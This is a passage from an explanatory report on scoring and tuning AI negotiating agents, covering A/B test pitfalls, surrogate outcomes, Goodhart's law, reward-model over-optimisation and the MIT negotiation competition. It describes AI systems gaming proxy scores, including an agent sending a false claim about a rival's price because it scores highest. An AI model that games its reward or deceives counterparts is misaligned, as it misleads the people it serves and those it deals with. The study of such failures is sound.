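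These calculations assume that shortages affect suppliers independently. If shortages usually come from something like a port closure, which affects every part at once, the test would record no help in four years out of five, however many suppliers took part. In the fifth year, all of A's suppliers and half of B's would help, a difference so large that the manufacturer would hardly need statistics to see it.

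### Spread to third parties

So far each supplier has responded only to how the manufacturer's agent treated it. Suppose instead that suppliers tell each other about B's hard bargaining, and as the news spreads, they all raise their opening quotes and settle at higher prices. Say every price rises by $1,000 times the share of suppliers that face B.

| Share of suppliers facing B | Average price with A | Average price with B |
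|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | n/a |
| Half (the test) | $100,500 | $98,500 |
| All | n/a | $99,000 |

During the test, the share is one half, so prices in both groups rise by $500. The increase cancels out when the manufacturer compares the groups, and B still appears to save $2,000. But if the manufacturer then uses B with every supplier, it will pay $99,000 instead of $100,000, a saving of only $1,000. Subtracting the $3,000 of lost help leaves it $2,000 worse off per supplier than it was with A.

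The comparison failed because it assumed that what happens to one supplier doesn't depend on which agent another supplier gets. Statisticians call this assumption *no interference between units*, and it is built into the standard notation for experiments. Athey and colleagues, for instance, write a person's outcome as Y(0) without the treatment and Y(1) with it, so each person has only two possible outcomes. If suppliers talk to each other, one supplier's price can depend on which agents all 200 were assigned, and two outcomes can't cover all the possible prices.

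A longer or larger test would only estimate the $2,000 difference between the groups more precisely, but the manufacturer wants to know the $1,000 difference between using B everywhere and using A everywhere. Assigning each region or trade to a single agent would help if suppliers talk mainly to others in the same region or trade.

Interference can also make a tough agent look worse than it is. If B's suppliers find out that others got a gentler agent, they may resent the unequal treatment more than the price. Their anger would lower B's results during the test but disappear once everyone faced B. Interference is weaker if suppliers don't know each other or their contracts forbid them to discuss terms. AI negotiators on the supplier side could make it stronger, because a software vendor that bargains for many suppliers would have a record of how the manufacturer's agent treated each of them.

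Reputation also affects firms outside the test. A parts maker that has never worked with the manufacturer might hear about B and decide not to bid. The manufacturer can't count this as a refusal, since it never made a request, and it may never learn that the firm existed.

### What would have happened otherwise

When a supplier turns down a rush order, it may be resentful or just have no spare capacity. To tell how many refusals each agent caused, the manufacturer needs to know how similar suppliers would have behaved after dealing with the other agent. The A/B test provides this comparison only until the manufacturer uses agent B with every supplier, which usually happens before the first few shortages.

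The company could still compare this year with last year, but many other things will have changed. If steel has become more expensive, prices will go up whatever the suppliers think of B. If one of the suppliers' competitors has closed, the remaining suppliers may have too many orders to do anyone a favour.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. The manufacturer might get from A to B through four successive versions, each of which lowers the price by $500 and the chance of help in a shortage by 12.5 percentage points. It tests each new version only against the last winner. In every test, the share of suppliers that help in a year differs by 2.5 points, about half a standard error, while the saving is easier to establish because the company can pool prices from many contracts. Each decision looks reasonable, but after all four the manufacturer saves $2,000 per supplier and loses $3,000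 of help, without ever having compared the final version with A.

In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that large platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day and keep a *holdout group* of users who get none of the changes. This lets them measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. Collis and his colleagues used Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on the effects of advertising, partly because users can take a while to adjust their behaviour.

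But a holdout group wouldn't reveal what B had done to the manufacturer's reputation. If the manufacturer left one supplier in a hundred with A, gossip would raise prices by $990 in both groups. The holdout suppliers would charge $100,990 and the others $98,990, so B would still appear to save $2,000.

### Short-term stand-ins

A company that can't wait for the outcome it cares about can instead measure a *surrogate*, an earlier outcome that predicts the later one. Medical researchers often do this. A cancer trial may take many years to show whether a drug helps people live longer, so they measure tumour size instead.

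In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a good surrogate must meet. Once a doctor knows a patient's tumour size, learning which drug the patient took should not improve the doctor's prediction of survival. In symbols,

W ⫫ Y | S, X

where *W* is the treatment, *Y* the final outcome, *S* the surrogate (or several of them) and *X* whatever the researchers knew about the patient beforehand. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and everything after the bar is already known. A drug that shrank tumours but damaged the heart would fail the *Prentice criterion*. Two patients with equally small tumours would have different prospects depending on whether they had taken it.

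Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into one predicted outcome, which they call a *surrogate index*. They use an older dataset that contains the surrogates and the final outcome to estimate how to predict the outcome from the surrogates. They then calculate that prediction for everyone in a new experiment, where the final outcome isn't available yet. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is their estimate of the long-term effect. Besides the Prentice criterion, the method needs random assignment (or something equivalent) in the new experiment and *comparability*, meaning that the same surrogates predict the same outcome in both datasets.

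They tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, a randomized trial had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside, built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, and applied it to only the first part of the Riverside data. With data on work, earnings and welfare payments from the first quarter alone, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points. With six quarters, it predicted 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would continue gave 11.7, which was far too high because the programme's benefits faded.

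The result is encouraging, but six quarters is much longer than most companies' tests. The surrogates also included early values of the outcome itself, since employment in the first year is part of employment over nine years. The manufacturer's closest equivalent would be help in early shortages, which it has too little of.

A supplier survey is quicker. Suppose the manufacturer's old records show that suppliers who were satisfied with its human buyers helped more often. It then surveys the suppliers in the A/B test, and because B is as courteous as A, both agents get the same ratings. The surrogate index therefore predicts the same amount of help from both groups. But if B's suppliers dislike the price and help half as often, the manufacturer will estimate the lost help at zero when it is really $3,000 a year. B affected future help in a way that the survey did not measure, much as the ratings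 in Hart and Schweitzer's fifth study did not reflect a drop in effort.

Athey and colleagues give a formula for the size of this error. When half of the suppliers face each agent and comparability holds, the part of the effect that the index misses is the average over all suppliers of

[h_B(s) − h_A(s)] × 4 × r(s) × [1 − r(s)]

Here *h_B(s)* and *h_A(s)* are the average help from B's and A's suppliers with survey rating *s*, and *r(s)* is the share of suppliers with that rating that faced B. If the Prentice criterion holds, the first bracket is zero and the index captures the whole effect. In the example, the ratings are the same in both groups, so *r(s)* is one half at every rating, the factors after the first bracket multiply to 1, and the index misses the entire effect.

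Comparability can fail too, especially when the treatment is new. Athey and colleagues describe a website that has learned from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. If it then tries a clickbait ad, clicks go up but purchases don't. A company could make the same mistake if it learned from its human buyers' records that happy suppliers tend to be helpful, then assumed the same would hold for a chatbot that is unusually good at pleasing people. Using several surrogates reduces the risk. For the website, the researchers suggest measuring time spent on the site as well as clicks. The manufacturer could also track how quickly a supplier answers routine questions and whether it agrees to small changes in delivery dates, which are minor favours that come up often.

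To find out whether such favours predict help in a real shortage, the manufacturer would have to follow some suppliers through one. A company can't check the Prentice criterion using data in which the treatment and the final outcome never appear together, and if it doesn't assume the criterion holds, it may learn very little. In the California study, dropping that assumption widened the estimate based on six quarters of data to a range from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies, but a library for supplier goodwill would have to start with some long studies of suppliers.

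### Google's advertising experiments

More than a decade ago, Google measured a delayed harm from its search advertising and changed its policy as a result. People who see many poor ads become less likely to click on later ones, an effect Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. Good ads have the opposite effect. A short test of showing more ads counts the extra clicks but misses most of the later change, because it ends before most users have changed their habits.

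Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated this learning from the immediate effect of the ads. They identified users by cookies, small files that mark a browser, and kept each cookie in the same group for months. At the end of the test, they gave both groups the same ads again. Any difference that remained in this *post-period* had to come from what the users had seen before. Running the test longer wasn't enough because the immediate effect drifted with the seasons and with other changes to the system, and even a small drift could hide the learning.

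A post-period gives no results until the test is over, so the researchers added a second experiment. Each day they took a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally got the old ads, and served them the new ads instead. They could then compare that day's set with the cookies that had been getting the new ads for months. Both groups got the same ads that day, so a difference in clicking reflected the ads they had been shown before. In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, up or down depending on the quality of the ads.

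The researchers then built models that predicted these long-term changes from short-term measures of ad quality. This resembles a surrogate index, but they had real long-term results to fit the models to. Each result took a study of about three months, so they had very few data points by Google's standards. The models worked for a fairly wide range of ad changes, but changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

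In 2011 Google began to factor an ad's long-term effect on users into the auction that decides which ads appear. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked at Google, reported that this was good for both users and the business. They were describing their own company's success, but an advertising company would be unlikely to cut its ads by half if it didn't believe the measurements.

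Google has since used long tests for other questions. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment that kept users in the same group for 78 days to include the effects of learning. Google counted a user who logged out or reset a cookie as a new person, so it repeated the analysis using only cookies and accounts older than the experiment. A manufacturer can track its suppliers more easily because it can identify them by name and tax number, although a new sales manager may not share her predecessor's opinion of the company. More recently, researchers at Google and Yale developed a mathematical model of ad auctions that adds users' future engagement to immediate revenue, according to PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift*.

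The ads case is easier to measure than the supplier case in most respects. Users see ads all the time and either click or don't, so Google had plenty of events to count. One user's irritation with ads probably has little effect on what another user clicks. Google also kept a group on the old ads throughout each study. Its main problem was delay, which it solved by waiting and designing the studies carefully.

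But Hohnhold and colleagues pointed out that experiments like Google's, which assign users to groups, are badly suited to measuring how a change affects advertisers and publishers, or how they respond to it. The manufacturer's test similarly misses parts makers that have never dealt with the company.

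## When optimising the measured part lowers the unmeasured part

Leaving goodwill out of an agent's score doesn't by itself reduce goodwill. Suppose tuning produces a version of Agent A that offers every supplier the early-payment trade, which leaves both sides better off. Suppliers are still as willing to help in a shortage as they were before. This is *mere omission*, in which the score leaves out goodwill but tuning doesn't harm it.

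The four-step move from A to B was different because each new version made suppliers less willing to help. The manufacturer used price as its *proxy*, the measured score that stands in for everything it wants. *Goodhart drift* is the gradual loss of something valuable but unmeasured when a system is tuned on a proxy that omits it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on how AI systems exploit their scoring rules, uses a simple case to show why leaving something out of a score can be harmless. If a proxy equals the true value plus a constant, its numbers are wrong but it still ranks every option correctly. If help in shortages is worth $6,000 whichever version the manufacturer uses, leaving it out lowers every version's score by $6,000, and the best version still scores highest. Drift happens only if goodwill differs between versions and the higher-scoring versions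 have less of it.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now usually quote a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

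*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the score. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of an agent on ten suppliers each and keeps the one with the lowest average price. The winner probably had some luck with its suppliers, so its later prices will be higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much higher to expect when true quality and luck are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The winner's true advantage over the average version is, on average, its measured advantage times

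Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

where *X* is true quality, *Z* is luck and Var is the variance. If luck accounts for half of the variance, a version that looks $2,000 better than average is really about $1,000 better. The company still gains by choosing it, so this kind of noise makes tuning less useful without making it harmful.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when tuning pushes the proxy outside the range where it worked. Suppose a company's human buyers paid between $99,000 and $103,000 for similar parts, and the suppliers they paid least were as reliable as the rest. The company concludes that a lower price is better. Its AI agent then negotiates the price down to $92,000, and the supplier stops maintaining its machines and ships faulty parts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and come with little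 warning.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone acts on a measure that was only correlated with the goal. For example, suppliers who like a company may both answer quickly and help it in shortages. If the company notices this correlation and rewards its agent for getting quick answers, the agent may learn to give every supplier a 24-hour deadline. Answers then arrive sooner, but the suppliers don't like the company any better, and some like it less.

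*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with their own goals. If suppliers learn that a buyer's agent scores itself on the discount from the opening quote, they can open at $110,000 instead of $104,000 and still settle at $100,000. The agent's measured discount rises from $4,000 to $10,000, but the buyer pays the same price. A software vendor that earns a fee for each closed deal could start with the suppliers who would accept any terms.

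### When every attribute uses the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually make the principal worse off. In the paper's model, the principal cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The principal's utility *U* rises with every attribute. A constraint function *C* also rises with every attribute and can't exceed zero, so once the resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An AI system changes the world step by step, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

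The researchers first proved that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the process wouldn't have finished. This happens without any intent to harm the omitted attribute. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related conclusion in 1991, that people paid for several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that earn them more.

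Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix is 5 of each, which gives a utility of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, which gives a utility of 18. If the site is then optimised for a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no value can go below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Utility falls to about 14.1, although it may rise at first as the mix becomes more even.

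The principal can still come out ahead when an attribute falls to its floor, because the principal may have gained more elsewhere. The main theorem therefore adds a condition. For every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least *u* must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Under this condition, any incomplete proxy can be ruinous. For every *u* and every omitted attribute, full optimisation leaves the principal with *u* or less if the attribute's floor is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails.

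Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave conditions that are enough to make these sets compact. They defined an attribute's *sensitivity* as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute *i*. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute increases, and must approach zero. Both *U* and *C* must be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. And a further unit of any attribute must always use at least some fixed minimum of resources.

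A real negotiation can fail to meet these conditions. Goodwill that depends on the supplier's profit does come out of the same surplus as the buyer's savings. But goodwill that comes from courtesy needn't fall as savings rise, because a polite message takes a language model almost no compute to write. Money doesn't obviously fit the sensitivity condition either, since a large company values the millionth dollar saved about as much as the first. This matters less than it may seem, because the supplier's walk-away point caps the buyer's savings on any contract. The outcome then depends mostly on how low the omitted attribute can go.

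In the parts example, the floor may be too high for the guarantee to apply. Suppose suppliers always help at a price of $100,000 or more, never help at $96,000 or less, and become steadily less likely to help as the price falls from one to the other. These assumptions match the earlier figures for agents A and B.

| Price | Saving compared with A | Expected value of help | Net change compared with A |
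|---|---|---|---|
| $104,000 | −$4,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| $100,000 (Agent A) | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| $98,000 (Agent B) | $2,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| $96,000 | $4,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| $94,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $91,000 | $9,000 | $0 | +$3,000 |

As the price falls, the manufacturer first gains, then loses, then gains again. Goodwill, worth $6,000, is gone by the time the price reaches $96,000, but below $94,000 the savings more than cover its loss. The final gain depends on unhappy suppliers doing nothing worse than refusing a favour. If suppliers pushed to $91,000 leave at the end of the year and each costs $15,000 to replace, the gain in the last row becomes a loss of $12,000.

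The theorem also concerns optimisation that runs to completion on a fixed proxy, whereas companies test a limited number of versions and sometimes revise their scores. An agent that stops at $98,000 is one of the harmful cases in the table, but the theorem does not cover this case because it does not establish when losses begin.

### Choosing by score

Many companies tune an agent by generating versions and keeping the ones that score well, much as a breeder selects animals. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price developed to describe evolution, separates what selection does to a trait from everything else that changes it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, showed that natural selection and most learning algorithms can be written in the same form. The equation is

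Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here *θ* is the trait's value in each version, *θ̄* is its average, and *w* is a version's share of the population after selection divided by its share before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. E is the average over the original versions.

Suppose an engineer has four versions whose suppliers help in 100%, 90%, 70% and 60% of shortages, for an average of 80%. She keeps the two that got the lowest prices, which happen to be the 90% and 60% versions, and the average falls to 75%. Each version she kept went from a quarter of the population to half, so its *w* is 2, and the others have a *w* of 0. The covariance between *w* and the rate of help is −5 percentage points, which equals the change in the average.

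The second term covers changes within the versions, which biologists call *transmission*. If a language model rewrites the two survivors, adding a friendly closing message that raises each one's rate of help by 3 points, this term is +3 and the total change is only −2. *Price's equation made clear* emphasises that neither term has to be the larger. Each rewrite could therefore improve an agent's manners even while selection on price was making them worse.

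The equation is true by definition, so it can't reveal whether the covariance is negative. But it does show what a given correlation would lead to. Suppose engineers have 100 versions, and that surplus and goodwill are both normally distributed across them. They rank the versions by surplus without error and keep the best one. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws are on average 5.015 standard deviations apart. The best version should therefore be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on surplus. Its expected goodwill is the correlation times 2.5:

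| Correlation between surplus and goodwill | Expected surplus of the winner | Expected goodwill of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +2.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | +2.5 | 0 |
| +0.3 | +2.5 | +0.75 |

Choosing the negotiator with the best deal terms leaves goodwill unchanged on average if the two are uncorrelated, and raises it if the correlation is positive. Only experiments with actual negotiators can determine the sign of the correlation. These effects are averages, so at a correlation of −0.3, the chosen negotiator would still have above-average goodwill about one time in five.

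Testing more versions lowers expected goodwill further, but only slowly. The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the best of 10,000 versions about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in surplus, so testing a hundred times as many versions would lower expected goodwill only from −0.75 to about −1.2. Repeated rounds of selection can lower it more. If a program makes ten new variations on each winner and picks the best again, each round raises surplus by about 1.5 standard deviations of that round's variation and shifts goodwill further.

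Errors in the ranking reduce both the gain in surplus and the shift in goodwill. If luck accounts for half of the variance in measured surplus, the winner's expected true surplus drops from 2.5 to about 1.8. With a correlation of −0.3 between surplus and goodwill, its expected goodwill rises from −0.75 to about −0.53. If the correlation is negative, a company that measures prices more precisely therefore selects more strongly against goodwill.

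The principal can still gain overall when surplus and goodwill are negatively correlated. Suppose one standard deviation of surplus is worth $1,000 per contract. The best of 100 versions then earns about $2,500 more than average. At a correlation of −0.3, the principal is worse off only if one standard deviation of goodwill is worth more than about $3,300. In general, one standard deviation of goodwill has to be worth more than one standard deviation of surplus divided by the size of the correlation. This seems plausible for a supplier of a critical part, but much less so for a supplier of printer paper.

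Goodwill can also fall because of a habit that has no effect on the price. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points out that a trait can covary with an animal's success without causing it, because it is correlated with a trait that does. Suppose one line in a prompt makes an agent both firm about its limit and curt. Only the firmness lowers the price, but engineers who select on price will also keep the curtness, which annoys suppliers. If they knew about the problem, they could remove the curtness and keep the firmness, regaining goodwill without raising the price.

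### Why the correlation can change sign

The correlation depends partly on the score. Suppose four versions of an agent divide the $20,000 surplus differently. Tougher versions lose some deals, as in the earlier comparison. The suppliers that signed help at rates that follow the same rule as before.

| Buyer's gain per closed deal | Deals closed | Buyer's gain per negotiation begun | Shortages in which suppliers help |
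|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 100% | $8,000 | 100% |
| $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 | 100% |
| $12,000 | 80% | $9,600 | 50% |
| $14,000 | 60% | $8,400 | 0% |

Across these versions, suppliers' help has a correlation of −0.94 with value per closed deal and +0.22 with value per negotiation begun. A company that scores only closed deals will pick the version whose suppliers never help, while one that scores all negotiations will pick a version whose suppliers always help.

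The second score loses its advantage when suppliers can't afford to walk away, as might be true of a small firm that depends on one large customer. If all four versions closed every deal, the two scores would be identical. Liang and Xu's simulations came close to this, with almost every negotiation ending in agreement.

The correlation also depends on whether the versions differ more in how much surplus they create or in how they divide it. An agent that misreads a supplier's offer or never finds the early-payment trade will do badly for both sides, so early tuning may raise both the buyer's profit and the supplier's goodwill. Biologists have a similar explanation, the *Y-model*, for animals that use one supply of food for two purposes. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* applies it to insects that need energy both to fly and to produce eggs. The best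 fliers will also lay the most eggs if the insects differ mainly in how much food they find, but will lay fewer if the insects differ mainly in how they divide it.

In a negotiation, let *T* be the total surplus and *x* the amount the buyer gets beyond half of it. The buyer then gets T/2 + x and the supplier gets T/2 − x. The covariance between their gains is

Var(T) / 4 − Var(x)

Suppose *T* and *x* are independent, with standard deviations across versions of $4,000 and $1,000. The correlation between the buyer's and the supplier's gains is then +0.6. If engineers discard every version that misses the joint gains, the standard deviation of *T* might shrink to $1,000, which would change the correlation to −0.6. If goodwill follows the supplier's gain, further tuning on the buyer's gain will then reduce goodwill. In a price-only negotiation between agents that always reach a deal, *T* doesn't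 vary at all, so the correlation is negative from the start.

Good negotiating models may already be near that point, at least in simple settings. The two models that tied in Liang and Xu's study achieved nearly all of the possible surplus, which leaves very little joint gain. A company could therefore see early versions of its agent improve both profits and supplier relations, conclude that the two improve together, and keep tuning after they no longer do.

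Strong optimisation can also find rare behaviour that hardly affects the correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which for a negotiating agent could be a fair offer, a curt offer, and a false claim about a rival's price.

| Output | How often the agent produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
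| Fair offer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Curt offer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| False claim | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The false claim gets the highest score, even though the correlation between the proxy and true quality is about 0.88, high enough that an engineer who checked a random sample would probably trust the score. If the agent writes five messages and sends the one that scores highest, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, mostly because it sends fewer curt offers. If it picks from 100 messages, at least one is a false claim 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47.

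### Research on reward over-optimisation

AI developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's judgments to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiments on it, using models from the GPT-3 family.

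Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced them with scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

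To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the distribution of the model's answers has moved from where it started. With *d* as its square root, the gold reward followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy, and the starting reward is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, the gold reward would peak when the proxy was used to select from about 150 answers, and fall back to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

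Larger proxy models gave better gold rewards and less over-optimisation, and more training data generally did the same. A larger language model didn't make over-optimisation noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the simplest form of regressional Goodhart would have slowed the gains without reversing them. They didn't think their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

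These results don't apply directly to negotiation. The gold reward came from another model, so the experiments couldn't capture differences between that model's scores and what people wanted. A proxy reward model is also an inaccurate estimate of the whole gold reward, whereas a contract's price is an accurate measure of one part of what the buyer wants. Better data reduced over-optimisation in the experiments, but recording prices more accurately won't make a score measure goodwill.

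*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the gold reward, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. So a company can over-optimise an agent even if it never defines an explicit score, for example by training it on pairs of transcripts in which managers picked the one with the better deal.

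El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the proxy and the goal is extremely large (the *tail* of the error). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors and optimisation stays useful.

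A score based on discounts could have heavy-tailed errors. If a supplier mistypes its opening quote as $1,040,000 and settles at $100,000, the agent gets credit for a $940,000 discount. With enough suppliers, a few such mistakes could determine which version wins, largely regardless of bargaining skill. Scoring the final price avoids this error, since the price of the parts contract can't go below $90,000.

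This rise and fall doesn't always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods such as best-of-n sampling. Depending on the conditions, true reward could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The parts contract has a recovery of this kind below $96,000. A company therefore can't assume that more tuning will continue the trend in its results, whether they have been improving or getting worse.

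Much of this research concerns changing a model's weights or choosing among its answers, but companies often tune negotiators by rewriting prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes a 2026 study by Wahi that used a prompt to make a model find and explain defects. One automatic change to the prompt raised the score for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to copy the wording that the score rewarded, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

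## Experiments with negotiators told or trained to win

Several kinds of experiment bear on whether the negotiators that get the best terms are also the ones counterparts least want to deal with again. Researchers have changed agents' instructions, compared many agents' scores, and trained models on the results of their negotiations. In most of these experiments, the counterpart is also a language model, and the two sides negotiate only once.

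### The MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other. Of the 278 people who entered, 197 submitted an agent for the final round. About three in ten said they had considerable or extensive negotiating experience. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their prompts.

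In the preliminary round, the agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round's three scenarios, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair, a landlord and a tenant negotiated a rental contract, and a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated terms of employment. The rental and employment scenarios each had several issues, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could make trades that left both better off.

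Some accounts of the competition give about 120,000 negotiations and others more than 180,000. The larger figure seems to include the preliminary round. If each of the 197 final agents met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios, once in each role, the final round had 197 × 196 × 3 = 115,836 negotiations. On the same basis, the 254 agents in the preliminary round had 254 × 253 = 64,262. The total is 180,098, which is the number of transcripts that Vaccaro and colleagues promised to publish.

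The researchers scored the agents on four measures:

- *Value claimed* was what the agent gained for itself. For the chair, this was the difference between the agreed price and the price at a used-furniture store. In the other scenarios it was the agent's own points, up to 3,500.
- *Value created* was the two sides' points added together.
- *Subjective value* was the counterpart's rating on the Subjective Value Inventory, the questionnaire about how a negotiation felt. Here the counterpart was another AI agent.
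- *Efficiency* was the number of messages the two sides needed.

An agent that reached no deal got nothing in the chair scenario and 500 points in each of the others. The competition therefore penalised impasses and bad impressions, which a score such as value per closed deal ignores. The entrants knew the four criteria before they wrote their prompts, so many were presumably trying to make a good impression as well as get good terms. Their agents may therefore differ from those a company would produce by tuning on price alone.

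### Warmth and dominance

To compare bargaining styles, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. GPT-4.5 also rated each prompt on dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on the agent's own interests. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. They then estimated

Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ × warmthᵢ + β₂ × dominanceᵢ + εᵢⱼ

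where *Yᵢⱼ* is agent *i*'s result in negotiation *j*, and *εᵢⱼ* is everything the equation leaves out. The coefficient *β₁* gives the change in the result that goes with one more point of warmth when dominance stays the same. For whether the agents reached a deal, which can only be yes or no, the researchers used a logistic version of the equation.

Warmer agents got better ratings from their counterparts and reached agreement more often, both in the chair scenario and in the scenarios with several issues. In the multi-issue scenarios, they also earned more points and created more value overall, because fewer of their negotiations ended in an impasse. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created.

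An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations at an average of 1,700 points, and a cold agent closes 60% at an average of 1,900. Each gets 500 points when talks fail.

| | Warm agent | Cold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 80% | 60% |
| Points per closed deal | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| Points per negotiation begun | 1,460 | 1,340 |
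| Points per negotiation begun, if both closed 98.9% | 1,687 | 1,885 |

As with agents A and B in the parts example, which agent a company keeps depends on how it scores them. The cold agent would have to close about 69% of its negotiations to match the warm agent's points per negotiation started.

Warm agents may have averaged fewer points per closed deal because they also closed poorer deals that cold agents lost, not because they conceded more to the same counterparts. Suppose each agent meets ten counterparts, eight of whom would give either agent 1,900 points. The other two would walk away from the cold agent but settle with the warm one for 900 points. The warm agent would then average 1,700 points per closed deal and the cold agent 1,900, even though both got identical terms from the eight counterparts that settled with both. To measure how much of the gap this explains, the researchers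 would need to compare the agents on negotiations that both were likely to close.

The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) emphasised the overall result that warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, also reported that aggressive agents could get strong terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to end in an impasse.

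In closed deals, more dominant agents earned more points for themselves but created less total value, so their counterparts must have lost more than the dominant agents gained. Vaccaro and colleagues described no significant effects of dominance on the other outcomes they studied, including the counterpart's rating. If a supplier's goodwill depended only on its profit, choosing dominant agents would reduce it, but the ratings seem to have depended more on warmth than on how hard an agent pressed for points.

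The competition suggests that a prompt can make an agent firm and friendly, rather than firm and curt as in the earlier example. According to MIT Sloan, an agent called Therapist 2.0 was told to put rapport above everything else and to use whatever it learned by listening to get as much value as possible. It reached deals, claimed and created value, and left its counterparts with a good impression. Another agent, called The Art of the Deal, was told to be ruthless and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed.

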